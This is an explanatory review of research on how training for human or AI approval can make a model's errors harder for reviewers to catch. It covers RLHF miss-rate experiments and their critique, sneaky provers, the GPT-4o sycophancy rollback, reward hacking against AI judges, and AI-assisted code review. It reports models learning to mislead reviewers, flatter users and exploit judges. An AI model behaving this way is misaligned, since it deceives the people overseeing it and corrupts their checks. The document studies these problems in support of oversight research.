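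Training on human approval can make errors harder to spot even if the model does not intend to mislead anyone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates this with a procedure that generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the reward model scores 2% of its wrong answers as if they were right. Keeping the best of 64 answers instead of generating just one raises the chance of getting such an answer from 2% to 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. If the model sometimes solved the problem and the reward model scored correct solutions higher, the same procedure would favour correct answers.

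The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between reward and what developers want grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the growth, but each round helps less than the last. The models that earned much of their extra reward by writing longer answers are a mild example of this gap.

Developers may not notice that their preference data are poor. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but barely changed the models' scores on the usual accuracy test.

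A higher miss rate after training is not always a bad sign. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 40 obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong, and reviewers catch only the obvious errors. They miss 10 of the 50 wrong answers, or 20%. If training turns all 40 obviously wrong answers into right ones, the miss rate rises to 100%, even though reviewers miss the same 10 errors and the model now gives 90 right answers instead of 50. To show harm, an experiment has to measure correctness as well as the miss rate, and preferably compare wrong answers given to the same questions before and after training.

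### Reviewers' verdicts before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One predicted how people had judged similar arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different reviewers (0.63) and higher than that for true correctness (0.49).

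Thirty-five reviewers from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Reviewers did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

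| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

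Correctness barely improved under any of these rewards. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have risen just because the model had stopped making easy mistakes. After one version of the reading training, reviewers were wrong more than half the time, although an "unsure" verdict on a correct answer also counted as wrong.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the change. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors than before, as did more than 70% of the reading reviewers. But with only ten programmers, the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

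### How the accepted wrong answers differed

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers often had obvious flaws. An argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their faulty reasoning about causes was less obvious. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented afterwards seemed to fit the answer better. It also picked real fragments of the passage that appeared to support a wrong choice, so a reviewer who looked up the quotation could still be misled.

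The wrong programs became harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed those. One program passed every test its reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests, but reviewers could locate its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

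Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, to test whether the flawed rewards had raised the miss rate, and had reviewers judge answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the training rewarded only the choice of answer, and reviewers often said they were unsure.

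Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting deception that examines a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. The method was almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### Could the model have answered correctly?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) read the code for these experiments and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. Their input was only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so the reward models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the story.

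The model in training did not get much of the story either, because the code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened texts contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When they repeated the original training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

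It is unsurprising that correctness did not improve in these conditions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a model that cannot yet solve its training problems learns whatever else earns a reward, such as neat formatting and a confident tone, while its answers stay wrong.

Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, asked it to reason before choosing an answer, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%, no better than guessing between two options.

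When Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the gain. Accuracy did not fall, which they take as a sign that the model had stopped exploiting the reward even without the full stories. They define exploitation as the reward rising while accuracy falls. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would not meet that definition, yet Wen and colleagues reported greater persuasiveness without greater accuracy.

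Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so their critique does not show how reviewers would judge the improved model. They retrained the reading model with only one of its two reward models. The 28% of answers that were still wrong might have been unusually convincing. Even so, reviewers might have accepted fewer wrong answers in total. If the miss rates from the original experiment applied, then out of every 100 answers, reviewers would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training (46.7% of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28).

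These objections apply less to the programming result, since running a program against even two easy tests gives some information about whether it works. But the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense code that reviewers found hard to read, but they did not retrain the programming model to check.

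### The reply, and what both sides accept

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. They also said that shortening texts is common among developers with less computing power than the largest companies. They still consider the effect on reviewers unintended, because they had neither instructed the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for it.

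The comparison with hurried people is reasonable up to a point, because many raters judge answers without reading the sources. But the reviewers in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they had more information than the reward models that stood in for people like them. The paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which did not include the story. The main text, however, presents the training as a standard RLHF procedure, and few readers would have guessed that the model usually had no way to find the answer.

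Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that this experiment shows how strongly the incentive affects ordinary RLHF. They think the experiment's reported effects are probably much too large.

The dispute does not affect two findings about the reviewers, which hold however the models came to write their wrong answers. Even before RLHF, reviewers accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. They also missed far more errors in one set of wrong answers than in another set responding to the same questions, so the way a model presents a mistake can greatly affect whether people notice it. It remains contested whether a developer who gives the model and the reward model proper information would end up with more answers that mislead reviewers.

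### When correct solutions become hard to check

Training can make errors harder to spot even when it doesn't reward human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on word problems from school mathematics, rewarding it only for reaching the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

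OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that 75 contractors made nearly twice as many mistakes judging whether solutions were correct when the solutions came from the heavily trained model as when they came from less optimized ones. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The figure counts false alarms as well as missed errors, so it is not a miss rate.

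To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, which had used roughly a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. They repeated the following steps for several rounds:

1. Train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
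3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied 3 by 5 to make Shawna 15, then multiplied by 5 again to make the father 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss that the first one should have used 3 instead of 5.

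By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before the training. But the model kept only about half of the accuracy improvement that training for correctness alone had produced. Researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. This part of their study is the closest to training on approval. With the smaller verifiers, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20% while its solutions remained convincing to the verifier. Larger verifiers became much harder to fool after a few rounds of retraining. Ten contractors in a pilot study judged solutions from successive rounds about equally well, but the pilot had design flaws, so it is weak evidence about whether the solutions would fool people.

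The method needs problems with known answers, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on long research proofs as on school arithmetic. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), proposes avoiding the legibility tax by training one model for accuracy, then training a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The second model has to keep the original answer, even if it is wrong. The training has to reward faithful rewriting as well as clarity, because a rewrite that only made a wrong answer sound better would defeat the purpose.

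### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company gives its users' approval more weight in training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

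OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

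Before the release, a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The update also did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The OpenAI episode is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse, and that this can mislead developers. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because the main fault was excessive agreement rather than false facts or broken code, and it became clear within days of the release. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, and its explanation was an early assessment.

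User ratings also differ from the paid ratings that Wen and colleagues wanted to imitate. People who press thumbs-up are usually rating replies to their own questions, so they may enjoy hearing that they are right. A paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to care whether the answers agree with the stranger. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction and regard user feedback as the better-documented danger.

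### Newer tests of rising approval

More recent experiments have reproduced parts of the pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after RLHF. More than 80% of the answers after training received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. On a separate set of political questions, the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%. These results do not show how many errors people missed.

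Rewarding persuasion directly has stronger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to change people's beliefs behaved much worse, partly because they made things up. They were rewarded for shifting beliefs, whether or not they did so honestly. The models became both better behaved and more persuasive when the researchers combined explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded.

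In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also came to sound more like a lawyer's, with more citations and legal jargon, and grew by 86 words on average. No human raters took part, so it is unclear whether the answers would have impressed a lawyer.

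The closest recent counterpart to Wen and colleagues' experiment is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This judge saw the whole problem and could solve about two-thirds of such problems itself, so the objection about missing information does not apply. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

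Training on the judge's approval at first raised the model's accuracy from slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 67% to a peak of about 73%, compared with 77% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. A model can therefore learn to exploit its judge even when it can solve many of the problems. Without the correct answers, the researchers would not have known when to stop training.

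Some of the model's tricks would probably not fool a person. For example, well before training ended, nearly all its solutions included remarks that imitated the judge or another participant. Other habits, such as an authoritative tone and unexplained shortcuts, resemble the features that mislead human readers. The judge also checked solutions more superficially, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, only made the model exploit the judge sooner.

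Kenton and colleagues had more success when they gave the judge a critique of each solution. They trained the same model to write the critiques, rewarding it more the less the judge approved of the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose to about 75%. They set a word limit because, in early trials without one, the critics wrote at such length that the judge almost always sided with them.

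## Do AI-written critiques help people find more errors?

AI-written critiques help people find more flaws in some tasks, but they don't always lead to better decisions. In a 2022 experiment, raters who saw AI critiques found 45% of the flaws that writers had hidden in summaries, compared with 27% for raters without them. In a 2024 experiment, professional programmers who started from an AI review found no more planted problems than those who worked alone. Both experiments used models that are now old. No published trial appears to have measured how many errors people miss when a late-2026 model helps them.

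### Critiques of summaries

A critique can show a reader where to look, which is the hardest part of checking. Someone reading the "/safedir" function may never think of "/safedir_old", but can quickly confirm the problem once a critique mentions it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid raters wrote summaries, then critiqued summaries written by a model. The researchers trained a model to imitate the raters' summaries and critiques, and to predict whether people would find a critique helpful. One critique corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game.

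In the main experiment, raters listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, without a time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with those it rated most helpful at the top. These raters could adopt a critique with one click, edit it or ignore it.

Raters who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone.

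These increases could just mean that raters accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters without the model's critiques missed the intended flaw 73% of the time, compared with 55% for raters with them. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, close to the 73% for unassisted raters. But assisted raters reported more flaws, so the number of invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

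The largest increase was in minor flaws, especially complaints that a summary had left something out. Raters also found additional serious flaws and inaccuracies, but those increases were smaller.

Longer lists of critiques had diminishing returns. In an earlier trial, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case.

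### How CriticGPT learned to review code

McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to programs. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote parts of an answer and explain what is wrong with them. Raters have trouble judging such a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so the researchers had contractors plant bugs:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an AI critic overlooks it in at least one of three attempts.
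2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses other severe problems, or includes trivial complaints or spurious problems. They also rate its overall quality.
3. The researchers train the critic through RLHF, with a reward model that predicts the overall ratings.

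Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But training with planted bugs also led CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs.

### Completeness and spurious problems

A critic that lists more possible problems is more likely to mention the real one, but also more likely to invent some. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this trade-off. The program makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, then makes the critic quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest total:

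total = reward model's score + *m* × number of quoted passages

The researchers choose *m*, the amount added to a critique's score for each passage it quotes. Suppose critique A quotes two passages and gets 1.0 from the reward model, while critique B quotes five and gets 0.4. A scores higher when *m* is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but B scores higher when *m* is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). At the standard setting of *m*, the chosen critiques quoted four passages on average.

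McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training other models. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on it, which was too expensive.

CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function contains both useful and doubtful comments. It correctly identified problems with similar directory names and symbolic links, and included a safer way to compare paths. But it also listed opening files only for reading as a flaw that could create vulnerabilities, although the task did not require a way to change files. A reviewer has to dismiss this criticism while still trusting the correct warnings.

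### Contractors with and without CriticGPT

The contractors had experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they had gaps in their knowledge and some bugs were difficult.

The planted bugs did not clearly favour CriticGPT or the human reviewers. They resembled CriticGPT's training data, which helped it, but contractors had chosen them partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them. The researchers also used naturally occurring bugs, which should favour people because an earlier human rater had caught them. Contractors still preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on these bugs.

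Some contractors started with a critique that CriticGPT had already written. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often edited them or added their own. Other contractors then rated the resulting critiques on the natural bugs, without knowing who had written each one.

| Who wrote the critique | Completeness | Spurious problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
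| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher than contractor alone | Most |

The people in these teams improved the critiques mainly by deleting bad comments, not by finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed. But the completeness ratings depend on contractors from the same pool, so a bug that nobody noticed would not have counted against any critique.

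### Serious problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT examine ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that CriticGPT had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

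The two figures cover different answers, so we can't conclude from them that critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem. Suppose second raters would notice a serious problem in 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without help. If the critic raises problems in 250 answers, including all 60, second raters would find serious problems in 24% of those 250 even without reading the critiques.

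CriticGPT would still be useful in that case, because a company could send only those 250 of the 1,000 answers to a second rater. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly with the reward model, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem. But choosing which answers to check is different from helping a person find the errors in them.

The 24% could also be too high because contractors agreed too easily after reading that an answer had a serious problem. The researchers had no independent reference labels to show when the contractors were wrong. A very small study of peer review in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a possible example of this effect. Four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the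 four people towards one opinion, or they may have agreed because they had the same limited information.

A better test would give the same answers to raters with and without critiques, so selection could not explain the difference. To measure suggestion, researchers could add critiques that describe invented problems in correct answers and count how many raters agree with them.

### Do critiques lead to better verdicts?

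A person who finds more flaws does not necessarily make better decisions. When raters have to choose between two answers, a critique that points out a flaw in each may not help them choose the better one.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether AI critiques help people find errors in solutions to difficult programming competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, along with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

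The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage. They had generated a large number of programs to find some that solved such hard problems, but the critic got only one attempt at each program and couldn't spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version, without the search they later added.

Saunders and colleagues got a similar result with summaries. Before their main experiment, they asked raters to compare summaries and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five people. Human-written critiques made individual raters significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques made only a small difference that could be due to chance. The result for human critiques suggests that critiques can help raters if they are good enough.

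In a larger experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge a critique more easily than the answer it criticizes (*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*). (This is a different team from the one that measured miss rates before and after RLHF.) The participants were 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. They answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams, alone or after seeing the work of an AI model from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives their accuracy for three of the four combinations of exam and model.

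| Exam and AI model | Alone | With two AI answers | With two AI critiques as well | With AI critiques of those critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to five questions out of 64, so chance could explain these gains. Critiques of critiques lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases. The results were better when people had written all the answers and critiques. In that condition, accuracy on an easier set of mathematics questions rose at every stage, from 66% to 94%.

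*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had less encouraging results. In one of its experiments, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After searching, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Programmers who start from an AI review

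Professional programmers already know how to review code, so they may gain less from an AI critique than crowd raters do. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. They reviewed short Python or Java programs, which they could also run. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. About 70% of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs.

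The programmers did some reviews without help and started others from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4). In a third condition, they received a review that mentioned every planted problem. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the programmers that an AI had generated it. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
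|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the programmers who started from them found hardly any others. If they had reviewed the code as thoroughly as the unassisted group and then added ChatGPT's findings, they would have found about 71%, assuming people and ChatGPT tend to miss different problems. The real figure would probably be lower, because some problems are easy for both to find, but it should still be higher than 50%. The programmers therefore seem to have looked less carefully for problems ChatGPT hadn't mentioned.

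The locations of the programmers' comments support this explanation. Programmers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the same lines as ChatGPT, while unassisted programmers, as a group, covered more of the code. For example, ChatGPT missed a serious bug in a function that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal but used base 8 instead of 16. A programmer who concentrated on ChatGPT's comments could easily overlook it.

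The programmers did report more problems with ChatGPT's help, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other problems that unassisted programmers found and 1.6 for those from ChatGPT. In one comment, ChatGPT praised a method's logic, then suggested adding comments to code that was already clear.

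The AI reviews did not save time either. Programmers took longer with them because they had to read each comment and check it against the code, although the differences were not statistically significant. This was true even of the complete review, whose comments were all correct. The researchers did not plant false comments in any of the reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how well the programmers would have rejected them.

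With only 72 reviews, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review is close to zero, but the margin of error ranges from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted problem.

### When should reviewers see the AI's comments?

Tufano and colleagues recommend that programmers review the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. This should keep the comments from narrowing their search, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

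Programmers may prefer the opposite order. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. The assistant used OpenAI's o4-mini and could search the company's code and the description of each planned feature. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests. The assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions.

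Most of the employees preferred to see the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. One worried that they would focus on the AI's suggestions and miss something else. They suggested looking for problems first, then asking the AI whether there were any more.

False alarms were another concern. The assistant wrongly reported a missing import, and some participants had trouble telling important comments from minor ones. In an earlier interview, an employee said people stop reading automatic checks that raise too many false alarms, and then miss the real problems. The study recorded opinions and behaviour but not how many errors people found, so the popularity of the AI-first version doesn't show that it helped them find more.

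### AI reviewers in everyday use

Developers of AI reviewers now try harder to avoid false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built into its coding agent, Codex. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search an entire project and run code. In a human evaluation, these abilities helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

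OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss a few more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. It wants comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes $10 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm does another $5 of damage. If a correct comment would save $100, it is worth showing when it has at least a 14% chance of being correct. If it would save only $12, the chance has to be at least 88%. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to mention a possible security hole even when the evidence is weak, but they should be almost certain before they complain about something trivial.

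When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train models, it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. No programmer has to read those alarms, so they don't frustrate anyone.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by humans. These figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed, and authors may accept needless suggestions or ignore correct ones.

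Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as the Codex model that writes code, so it may miss the kinds of mistake that model makes. OpenAI has seen no clear sign of this so far, but says it cannot measure the problem directly.

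AI comments also cover a narrower range of topics than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that more than 95% of AI agents' comments were about defects or possible improvements. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and shared knowledge. If an AI review replaces that discussion, the team may understand its code less well, which would make later errors harder to spot.

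### How good are the newest critics?

Current models catch nearly all planted bugs in short programs. For *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review Python and Java programs in November 2026. The study had no human reviewers, so it measures the quality of the critiques but not whether they help a person reviewing code.

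Jin and Chen found that models rejected many more correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect. With the most carefully corrected reference labels, the models' false alarm rate was 3.7% when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Their miss rates were 1.0% and 0.8%, respectively.

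The explanation and the fix can make a verdict much easier to check. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It explained that the function, given 35 and 21, keeps calling itself with 14 and 21 and never finishes. A programmer can confirm this in seconds and run the proposed fix, which returns the right answer, 7.

When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. But when the models rejected a correct program, about 29% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. A programmer who accepted such a fix without testing it could break working code.

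At Farrag's rates for reviews that include an explanation and a fix, a model that reviewed 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would flag about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones. If only one of the 100 were buggy, it would flag that one and about 6 correct programs. Longer programs with natural errors could be harder for the models, so these rates may not apply to a large software project.

Some of the models' apparent false alarms turned out to be real bugs. In one collection of programs, the original test code never ran its checks, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag corrected the labels, then investigated programs that were now labeled correct but that the models still rejected. This exposed 39 more defective programs, and for 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect.

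## Which other kinds of AI help improve checking, and which mislead?

AI that shows evidence without giving a verdict can help people check AI answers, especially if they judge only the cases in which the AI is unsure. In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, this combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. AI verdicts and explanations have often led people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. In several experiments, people who checked an AI's answers were less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted them all.

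### Explanations compared with search results

An AI can help a reader check a claim by giving its own verdict and reasons, or by finding sources and letting the reader decide. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 80 crowd raters. Each rater judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia and worded to mislead.

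One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had selected, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation based on those passages, and a fourth saw both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
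|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, raters were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But raters who read the explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5) judged 78% of the claims correctly, so a rater who accepted every verdict would have been right more often than the group that read the explanations.

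Raters who rejected a wrong verdict had often noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then named those same places in its explanation. A newer model would probably leave fewer such clues.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested search evidence with a stronger AI checker and a rule for deciding which cases people should judge. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users. The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. It agreed with the reference labels 87.7% of the time. Without its help, individual crowd raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time.

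To find cases where people might do better, the researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and measured how consistent the rest were:

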